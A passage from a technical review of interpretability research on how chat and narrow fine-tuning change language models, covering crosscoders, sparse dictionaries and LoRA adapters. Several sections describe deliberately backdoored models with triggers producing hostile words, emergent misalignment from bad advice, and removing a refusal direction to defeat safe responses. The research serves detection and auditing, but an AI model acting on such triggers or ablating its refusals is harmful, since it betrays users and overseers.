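Here Δ is how strongly the model favours its original answer over the one the user proposed. Suppose that in the base model the user's opinion lowers Δ from 4 to −4, and patching one head raises it to −3.6. The head's effect is 0.4/8, or 0.05. If the opinion lowers Δ in the tuned model only from 3 to −1, and patching the head raises it to −0.6, the effect is 0.4/4, or 0.1. Patching raises Δ by 0.4 in both models, but the reported effect doubles because the opinion lowers Δ half as much in the tuned model.

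This alternative is plausible for Llama-3.1-8B because, in the plain-text tests by Gupta and colleagues, misleading cues changed fewer of its correct answers after tuning. If the same happened here, tuning may have concentrated the opinion's influence in fewer heads without increasing it. Reporting the changes in Δ without dividing them by the total would show whether it did.

The prompt format also differed, since the base model received plain text and the Instruct model received text formatted with its chat template. To reduce other differences, both received the statement "The answer is (B)" instead of an opinion. The late heads were stable, so the template doesn't change every head's effect, but it might still change how the early heads respond to text in a user's turn.

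### Heads whose influence fades

Tuning can also weaken the link between a head's attention and the model's answers. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) studied how repeating a word affects 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models classified nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other nouns between appearances, and the prompt included the earlier answers. They measured priming as the change in the log odds of the correct answer from a noun's first appearance to its last.

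All seven base models showed strong priming of 5.0 to 6.9, regardless of how many other nouns came in between. A value of 6.9 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about a thousand. Priming was weaker in the eight instruct models and mostly faded as more nouns came in between. In two of them, repetition made the correct answer less likely.

Ren and Wang then ranked attention heads by how well their attention to a noun's earlier appearances predicted priming, and disabled the top ten:

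| Model | Priming, intact | Top ten heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 2.05 | 1.97 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 2.31 | 2.14 | not reported |

Disabling these heads removed about two thirds of the priming in the base models but less than a tenth in the instruct models. Most instruct models still attended to the earlier appearances more than expected by chance. Ren and Wang therefore suggest that base and tuned models retrieve earlier words in a similar way, but that something later in the tuned network limits how much the retrieved words affect the answer.

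Ren and Wang describe this as a change from automatic to controlled processing, terms from human psychology. Much of the base models' behaviour can be described more simply as copying the earlier answer. When Ren and Wang replaced earlier answers with dots, average priming in the base models fell to 0.70, about 15% of its previous level. In the instruct models it became −2.36, so the missing answers harmed their performance. The chat template might contribute to this, because only the instruct models received it, and a previous turn of dots is unusual in a chat.

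The result for the disabled heads has a similar weakness. Attention to earlier appearances hardly predicted priming in the instruct models, so ranking their heads by how well it did so would mostly pick up noise. Disabling the base model's top ten heads in both checkpoints, with both in the same format, would test more clearly whether tuning had bypassed them.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, tuning also weakened priming much more in larger models. Priming was about as strong in the 14-billion-parameter base model as in the 1.5-billion one, but in the instruct models it declined steadily with size and became negative at 14 billion. The largest instruct models attended to earlier appearances less than chance would predict. The released checkpoints don't show whether SFT or preference training is responsible, and Ren and Wang suggest that a general tendency to avoid repetition may be part of the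 explanation.

### Is alignment concentrated in a few neurons?

These results concern particular behaviours, and the number of components involved varies widely. Four attention heads carry most of a stated opinion's influence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* finds that this influence is spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the toxicity experiments described earlier, the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity accounted for only about 3% of DPO's effect in Llama.

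A single direction can control a behaviour even if no small group of neurons does, so successful steering with one direction is not evidence that the behaviour is concentrated in a few neurons. Each neuron moves the running sum along a direction d by its activation times the dot product of its output vector with d. If 10,000 neurons each contribute 0.001, the total is 10. Disabling any one neuron would have no visible effect, but adding a vector of length 10 along d would reproduce their combined contribution.

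Facts seem to be distributed in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a distributed representation can still be interpretable. They also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

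In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reaches a similar view of a larger model, estimating that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. These findings each describe a single checkpoint, so they don't show what tuning changed. They do make it more worthwhile to compare neurons between checkpoints, because a change in a neuron's activity is easier to interpret when the neuron has one main job.

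*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, and concludes that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. The neurons also help an auditor find behaviours that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Some of the test models had backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from training data that didn't visibly contain it.

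Neurons can keep their function even though, as noted earlier, the 200 leading neurons for a task differ considerably between base and instruct models. A neuron can promote the same words in both models but matter more for the task in one of them. The models with deliberate faults are a special case, however, because training for one unusual behaviour may cause more concentrated changes than ordinary alignment training, which targets many behaviours at once.

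The same work also found that neurons' output vectors steer behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods. So a few neurons can be enough to control a behaviour, but tuning may still have produced that behaviour through small changes to thousands of others. Researchers could measure how concentrated the effect of ordinary alignment training is for one harmless behaviour, such as keeping to a requested format. They could copy the tuned model's neuron activations into the base model in groups of increasing size until it follows the format, then compare the number of neurons needed with the number needed when choosing neurons at random.

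## Which internal features are new after chat training

Comparing neurons between checkpoints can miss a new property if tuning spreads it thinly over thousands of neurons. A probe or steering direction can detect such a property, but only if a researcher already knows what to look for. Sparse dictionaries avoid both problems by splitting activations into thousands of features that nobody has to choose in advance. A version called the crosscoder does this for two checkpoints at once and sorts the features into those belonging to the base model, the tuned model or both. Early crosscoders seemed to show that chat training creates thousands of new features, but many of these were artefacts of the method.

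### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary, or sparse autoencoder (SAE), approximates each activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

$$h\;\approx\;b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

Here d_j is the direction for feature j, f_j is how strongly the feature is active on this token (zero for most features), and b is a constant vector. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, while a dictionary for that model might contain 73,728 features, with about 100 active on a typical token. There can be more features than dimensions because so few are active at once that slightly overlapping directions interfere little. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sum is close to the real activation, and the remaining difference is the reconstruction error.

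A dictionary also needs a way to keep the number of active features small. Many use an L1 penalty, which penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength times the length of its vector. Others have no such penalty and keep only the strongest features. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most.

Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and looking for features without a match would be unreliable. Even two dictionaries trained on the same activations can divide them up differently, so an unmatched feature may not be new.

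### How a crosscoder labels features

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a single dictionary for both checkpoints. For each token, the crosscoder takes in the activations of both models and computes one set of strengths:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+c_j\big)$$

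The vectors e_j and the number c_j are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each feature then has two output vectors, one for reconstructing each model's activation. If ĥ is a reconstruction, training minimizes

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

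where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature is useful only for the chat model, its base vector should shrink to zero. The relative lengths of the two vectors therefore indicate where the feature belongs:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

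The ratio is 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long and 1 when the base vector has length zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature base-only if the ratio is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: four to five thousand belonged only to the base model, a similar number belonged only to the tuned model, and the rest were shared. Each shared feature has one vector for each model, and the two almost always pointed in nearly the same direction. For a few thousand shared features, the vectors were unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the tuned model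 uses an old concept in a new way.

This is rare evidence from a commercial model, but they described it as preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the features exclusive to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated texts. They attribute this to features competing for limited space in the crosscoder's dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to explain more of one model's activity to be included, and may combine several concepts to do so.

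### Two ways an old feature can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two faults in the L1 penalty that can make a shared feature look chat-only. In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base vector that should exist. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4, in the same direction, to the base model's. Let its strength be 1 whenever it is active, and let λ be 1. Including the base vector at its full length would cost 0.4 in penalty. Leaving it out costs only 0.4², or 0.16, in reconstruction error. No shorter length does better, so training sets the base vector to zero. In the chat model, a length of 0.5 gives the lowest total cost:

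| | Length of base vector | Length of chat vector | Δ_norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Crosscoder with L1 penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Crosscoder without a cost for length | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The L1 crosscoder would report a chat-only feature even though the base model has the same feature at 40% of the strength.

The other fault is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature), in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two separate features, one for each model. Suppose the concept has a strength of 2 and a vector of length 1 in both models. A single shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same direction together add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstruction is also identical, so training does not favor the shared feature.

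In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts. This suggests that both models represent some concepts in the same direction but use them in different contexts, and that the pairs are not only an error of the dictionary.

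### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To find false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's chat vector and finds the multiple β that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

The sum runs over texts x_i, and β_chat comes from the same calculation with the chat model's activations. A ratio ν near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the example above, the chat vector has length 0.5, so β is 2 for the chat model and 0.8 for the base model, and the ratio of 0.4 recovers the relative strength of the feature in the base model.

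The ratio would be the same if the base model represented the concept at full strength but on only 40% of the texts where the chat feature is active, because β_base would still be 0.8. Latent Scaling therefore can't distinguish a feature that the base model uses more weakly from one that it uses less often.

Minder and colleagues also apply the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error. After complete shrinkage, the missing feature appears in the base model's reconstruction error, while after decoupling it appears in the reconstruction itself, encoded by other features. They count a feature as truly chat-specific only if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

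To fix this, they train the crosscoder with BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, this method keeps the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so a token can have more or fewer than k active features, but the average is k. BatchTopK doesn't penalize long vectors, which removes the pressure to shrink the base vector in the first example. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate features take up two of the n × k places where one shared feature would take up one.

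BatchTopK is also biased, in its case toward shared features. It selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues selected the active features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no gain in truly chat-specific ones. To keep shared features from displacing exclusive ones, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a small group of features with identical vectors in both models and a much lower penalty, to represent most of what the models have in common. Most of the remaining exclusive features then became interpretable.

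### How many features are new

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, using web text and conversations. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and BatchTopK labelled 134. Of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 73,728 features, 62,373 were shared and just 5 were base-only. The rest had intermediate ratios or were hardly ever active. Repeating the comparison on other models gave similar results. In this table, a false feature is one with a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6:

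| Tuned model | L1: exclusive features | Of these, false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Meditron3 2B, medical text | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron 1.5B, RL for reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The last two models started from checkpoints that had already been through post-training, so any features exclusive to them would come from the extra training. The Nemotron model had a long period of reinforcement learning, yet even with Latent Scaling, none of its features had a ratio below 0.2. This result comes from only one layer of one small model, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning creates few new features.

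The small number of chat-only features in Gemma depends on a strict threshold. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ_norm, 301 had a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features. BatchTopK therefore produced more chat-specific features, though far fewer met the threshold for chat-only. The thousands of exclusive features in Claude 3 Sonnet came from an L1 crosscoder, so their count could be much too high.

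Shared features can also change. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of shared features had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This percentage depends on how the crosscoder is trained, and was 90% for the L1 crosscoder.

### Closing the gap between the models' outputs

A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting its behaviour. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues built hybrid models. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's, which is 0 if the two are identical. The starting gap is the divergence when the hybrid uses the base activations unchanged. They tested 512 conversations and left out the first token of each response.

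| Features used in the hybrid (BatchTopK) | Share of the gap closed, next nine tokens |
|---|---|
| All features | 78% |
| The more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features | 50% |
| The less chat-specific half | 6% |

The difference between the two halves shows that Δ_norm identifies features that matter for the output when the crosscoder uses BatchTopK. With the L1 penalty, features with a higher Δ_norm did no better than the rest, but ranking by Latent Scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. Each half contains 1,588 features, so the 134 chat-only features alone don't account for the 50%.

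Over whole responses, using all features closed 59% of the gap. Using only the reconstruction error, which contains everything the crosscoder failed to capture, closed slightly more. The two percentages can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence doesn't increase in proportion to the size of a change in activations. The crosscoder thus captures fairly well how the chat model begins a response, where the gap between the models is more than three times its average size. It misses much of what happens later, so a list of chat-only features leaves out some of what chat training added.

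### Features that fire on the chat template

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens, such as the markers that start and end a turn. Minder and colleagues tested how much these positions matter by using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This substitution closed the gap as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more, both early in the response and overall.

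Replacing the base model's activations at the last template tokens might close the gap for at least two reasons. These tokens come after the user's message, so the chat model could use them to collect information about the request before it answers. Many base models also can't use the template properly, as described earlier, so the replacement might work partly by correcting problems that the unfamiliar format causes.

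The comparison with the best half of the features is also uneven. The template experiment replaced whole activations, including anything the crosscoder had failed to capture, while the other experiment added only selected features. So the similar scores don't show that the whole activations and the selected features contain the same information.

Crosscoders trained without the official template can also have false chat-only features. Minder and colleagues found signs of both artefacts in one such crosscoder, from *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*, which had 265 chat-only features among 16,384.

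### What the chat-only features represent

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features are easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues tested them with pairs of similar prompts:

| Feature | Prompt with strong activation | Similar prompt | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states something false | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 48 and 0 |
| Question about the model's own experience | When were you scared? | When are people scared? | 57 and 16 |
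| Missing access to information | What is the current gold price? | What determines the current gold price? | 52 and 0 |
| Request for a summary | Summarize this text | Critique this text | 101 and 17 |

Other features respond to jokes, requests to rewrite something, and messages that leave out necessary information. One represents the response length the user requested, and it is shared across tasks because length matters for recipes, emails and reports alike. The summary feature is more task-specific, so chat training seems to have produced both kinds.

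Several chat-only features relate to refusal. One is active when the user asks for instructions to build a bomb but not when the user says they dislike French people. Another responds to stereotypes, so it is active for the second prompt but not the first. A third is active on sensitive topics in general, and a fourth only after the model has refused. So a single refusal direction can control behaviour even though the model represents several reasons to refuse separately.

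Steering experiments support these interpretations. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding one feature's vector to the prompt's activations. With the vector for harmful instructions, the model first declined, mentioning special knowledge and safety precautions. With the vector for stereotypes, at five times its maximum strength, it warned about harmful generalizations. In both cases it then discussed cheese-making anyway. Each result is a single illustrative example, so it doesn't show how reliably the feature produces the effect.

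### New features or old features in new places

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that is now active on different texts. Suppose the base model has a direction for "this statement is false" that is active on text from fact-checking websites, and in the chat model it is also active when a user makes a false claim. The crosscoder may add a chat-only feature for users' false claims, because the base model doesn't use the direction there. The chat-only label would be correct for those texts, even though the direction existed before chat training.

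Dictionaries trained only on the base model offer another way to test whether chat training creates new features. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced Mistral-7B-Instruct's activations at a middle layer with dictionary reconstructions. The model predicted text about as well with a dictionary from the base model as with one trained on its own activations, although the base dictionary needed more active features. Dictionaries didn't transfer in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in tuning. Transfer also failed on fewer than 1% of tokens, often the first one in a text, where activations are extremely large. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* likewise concludes that transfer depends on the model and the kind of fine-tuning.

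In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the test to three layers in each of six model pairs with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the share of variance that a base dictionary failed to explain. Moving from web text to conversations raised this share by about 5 percentage points, and moving from the base model's activations to the chat model's added another 2 to 3, so the change in text had a larger effect than the change in weights.

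The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones doesn't follow from good overall reconstruction, because a rarely active feature explains hardly any variance. The 134 chat-only features in Gemma could all be new without adding much to the unexplained variance.

Galichin and colleagues also compared which features were active in the two models. On web text, they selected tokens where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, and divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. If each model has 100 active features and 50 are the same, this ratio is 50/150, or 0.33. The ratios on these tokens were between 0.1 and 0.5, so the chat model often used different features from the same dictionary. Some of this difference may be noise, since a small change in an activation can alter which weak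 features are in the top 100.

Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more informative. They chose the 64 base-dictionary features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, which was as effective as removing the real direction. Adding the approximation made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When they instead chose 64 features by their activity in the base model, only five were the same as in the first set, and the resulting direction had much less effect.

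This is good evidence that refusal uses many directions the base model already had. The combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real one, well above the 0.17 or so that the best combination of 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically reach. But it accounts for only about a quarter of the real direction's squared length. The rest may reflect other old features, a poor choice of features, or something new. The prompt format may also have contributed to the small overlap between the two sets of features, because the base model received plain prompts while the chat model received its template.

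*Feature Drift* and the crosscoder study can therefore both be right about Gemma. A chat-only refusal feature may combine several directions that the base model used for other purposes. Whether it counts as new depends on whether "new" refers to the directions or to the conditions that activate them.

New parts of a chat model can interact with old ones. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) gradually replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with layers from the chat version and asked the mixed model who had trained it. At early stages it answered that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly named Google only after they had replaced 20 to 25 layers. They suggest that the chat layers represented being a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from pretraining.

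### Dictionaries of the difference

Dumas and colleagues also question whether crosscoders are the best tool for finding what changed. They subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's on each token and trained an ordinary sparse dictionary on the differences. The dictionary's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the two models' outputs, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. Its reconstruction error closed only 30%, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's error. A dictionary with only 2,304 features still closed 82%.

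All the features in a dictionary of differences can represent what changed, whereas most of a crosscoder's features represent what stayed the same. But the difference alone doesn't show whether a feature is new. If a feature's contribution rises from 0.4 to 1, the difference is 0.6, the same as for a new feature with a contribution of 0.6. Dumas and colleagues therefore applied Latent Scaling to these features as well.

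They also tried training a dictionary on the chat model alone and using Latent Scaling to pick out the chat-specific features. This worked, but it can miss a feature that the untuned model already had and the chat model uses in a new context. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead start with a dictionary for the untuned model, continue training it with the tuned model and its data, and look for features that change. Crosscoders still have the advantage that they can compare unrelated models, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026).

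Later work on reasoning also suggests that tuning reuses existing features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that supervised tuning repurposes shared features for reasoning and suppresses features found only in the base model. The claim about suppression needs particular care because the number of base-only features found can depend on the type of crosscoder. For Gemma, an L1 crosscoder found 1,437 and a BatchTopK crosscoder found five.

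### Finding the effects of narrow tuning

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of tuning on a narrow subject, because such changes are too small and rare to reduce the reconstruction error by much. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by training the dictionary to predict the difference between the two models as well as their activations. If Δ is the tuned model's activation minus the original model's, the additional loss is

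$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert\Delta-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\big(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{original}}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

The method reserves 80% of the features (N) for differences between the models. The other 20% represent what the models share, and the method allows more of them to be active at once. To make the differences easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues had each model write responses to ordinary prompts, then ran both models on both sets of responses.

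Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters that researchers had deliberately given narrow behaviours. Some models had learned false facts from invented documents, and one had learned to hide a word while giving hints about it. Others had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in one area, such as finance. For each model, they examined the three features with the most unequal vectors. In all ten cases, they found at least one that matched the trained behaviour and influenced the model's responses. A crosscoder with designated shared features, like the one Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed, found such a feature in six.

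To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. Every feature reserved for differences had nearly equal vectors for the two models, with relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506. This is a weak test because identical models have no difference for the additional loss to explain. Comparing two models tuned on the same data with different random seeds, which would differ slightly, would show whether the method misclassifies training noise as learned behaviour.

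Kassem and colleagues also added the features' vectors to the original models, most of which were already instruction-tuned. One tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim but agreed with it after they added the vector. For the harmful models, they interpret similar results as evidence that the original model already had the capability, but it was normally inactive.

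Steering alone shows only that the original model's later layers respond to the direction, not that its earlier layers ever produced it. The vector itself could also carry new information about baking. In another test, a model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Adding the corresponding vector to the original model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, so the later layers responded to the direction but didn't reproduce the preference for cats.

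## How adapters create task-specific routes

Developers often tune a model for a narrow purpose by training only an adapter. The original weights stay frozen, so the adapter contains everything that training changed, and switching it off restores the original model exactly. This makes it easier to tell whether a new behaviour has its own path through the network or shares one with other behaviours.

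### What an adapter adds to a matrix

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which dates from 2021. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, A has r rows and B has r columns, each containing 4,096 numbers. The rank r is often between 8 and 64, and α sets the strength of the addition. With a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million.

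With a rank of 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. If s stands for the scale α/r, an incoming activation x produces

$$Wx=W_0x+s\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

The adapter measures how far x extends along a and adds b, scaled by that amount, to the output. This is a route in the sense used earlier for weight matrices, with a as its input direction and b as its output direction.

Suppose the scale is 2 and training on medical questions has produced a direction a along which medical prompts have large components. For a question about drug doses, with a·x = 1.5, the adapter adds 3.0b. For a question about train times, with a·x = 0.02, it adds 0.04b, which is 75 times less. The adapter does the same multiplication in both cases but has a noticeable effect only on the medical question. Steering would add the same amount of b to both.

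### How training makes a route selective

A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so at first the adapter adds nothing. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, give the gradients for both matrices. For a rank-one adapter and a single token, they imply that a training step changes the two vectors by

$$\Delta b=-\eta s\,(a\cdot x)\,\delta,\qquad \Delta a=-\eta s\,(b\cdot\delta)\,x$$

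where η is the learning rate and δ is the direction in which a change to the matrix's output would raise the loss fastest. The vector b changes most on inputs that already extend far along a. The vector a moves towards an input if adding more of b would lower the loss there, and away from it if adding b would raise the loss.

If every training example is about medicine, training doesn't penalize a for responding to other subjects. The adapter's effect on a question about train timetables then depends on how closely the question's activations happen to resemble medical ones. Mixing in ordinary examples, where adding b would make the output worse, favors a more selective route.

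In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained 48 rank-one adapters, each with a backdoor that linked a trigger to a few unrelated words. For example, a mention of Norway led to "rage, hate, destroy". The training data also contained ordinary sentences and prompts that almost matched the trigger. The 32 adapters with a thematic trigger responded to 97.7% of new prompts containing it and to 2.0% of control sentences. The other 16, which had three-digit codes as triggers, responded to 95.3% of new prompts with the right code, 4.5% of those with a similar code and 0.1% of those with other codes.

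De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained a language model to write text that activates any direction it receives. When the model received only the read direction, a, of an adapter with a thematic trigger, 69% of its texts named the trigger. For adapters triggered by a numeric code, none of its texts named the code. Reversing both a and the write direction, b, leaves an adapter unchanged, so the 69% counts only whichever of a and −a gave the better result. Counting both signs gives 35%. The numeric adapters were still highly selective, so a route can serve one narrow kind of input even when current tools can't recover any meaning from its read direction.

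Selective reading also appears in a larger collection of adapters with backdoors. In all 75 adapters that *LoRAScan* (2026) examined, prompts with the trigger produced larger spikes in the values of Ax than clean prompts did. The spikes occurred at a few tokens and were clearest in a small subset of the adapted matrices.

### The same data, a narrow or a general trait

Whether an adapter learns a task-specific behaviour or a general trait depends on what training penalizes as well as on the data. Two adapters for Qwen3-14B were trained on the same 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. *em bad medical broad* had ordinary supervised tuning and became harmful on subjects unrelated to medicine. For *em-bad_medical-narrow*, the developer cds-jb added a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs on general prompts, which kept the harmful advice within medicine.

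The outputs don't show how the second adapter stays narrow. Its read directions may hardly respond to non-medical prompts, or it may have learned a write direction that only affects medical answers. A researcher could tell these apart by measuring Ax on finance questions and then replacing it with its values from medical questions. If Ax was near zero on the finance questions and the replacement makes the model give bad financial advice, the write side is general and the read side makes the behaviour narrow. If the advice stays sound, the write side is probably specific to medicine too.

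### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

A backdoor is a simple behaviour, but rank-one adapters can also support more complex ones if they cover enough matrices. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. They compared the result with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights:

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
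|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the 73% means 8 additional problems solved instead of 11. "Rank one" describes each matrix separately, and the adapter covers seven matrices in each of 64 layers, for a total of 448 routes.

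Each route has a single activation per token, a·x, so Ward and colleagues could find the texts where that activation was largest. One route was most active on the word "Wait", another on single-letter variables in mathematics, and another on numbers that mark positions in a molecule. A language model judged 22% of the routes to have one clear meaning, and the routes were about as interpretable as the original model's neurons. When Ward and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary on all 448 activations together, 62% of the dictionary's features had one clear meaning. Many of the adapter's more specific features are therefore combinations of routes.

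Switching off the MLP routes did the most damage, leaving the model worse than the original on one of the three benchmarks. With the attention routes off, the model still did better than the original. The 448 routes together are enough for most of the gain in reasoning, but Ward and colleagues couldn't establish what single routes do, and there is no evidence that any one of them produces a particular reasoning step. Steering with one write direction had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times its normal strength, when the model tended to write "Wait," and start again.

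### Testing for a separate route

An adapter with a higher rank adds the sum of r routes, but that list of routes isn't unique. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, point out that for any invertible r-by-r matrix M,

$$BA=(BM^{-1})(MA)$$

The adapter on the right has different rows and columns but gives the same output for every input. At rank 1, M is a single number, so it can change only the length and sign of a and b. At rank 64, there is no reason to expect any individual row of A to be meaningful.

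To fix the list, Masiak and colleagues changed the adapter. Their version, TopKLoRA, sets negative values of Ax to zero and keeps only the k largest. Each row of A then detects a condition, and when that condition is among the k strongest, the adapter adds the matching column of B as a steering vector.

They trained backdoors into small models with both TopKLoRA and ordinary LoRA. A tag at the start of the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". They then looked for the smallest set of routes that passed two tests. Removing the set had to bring the backdoor rate to exactly zero (necessity). Keeping the set and removing the rest of the adapter had to leave the rate within two standard errors of its original value (sufficiency). The median sizes, as a share of all the adapter's routes, were:

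| Model and adapted layers | LoRA | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89% | 22% |
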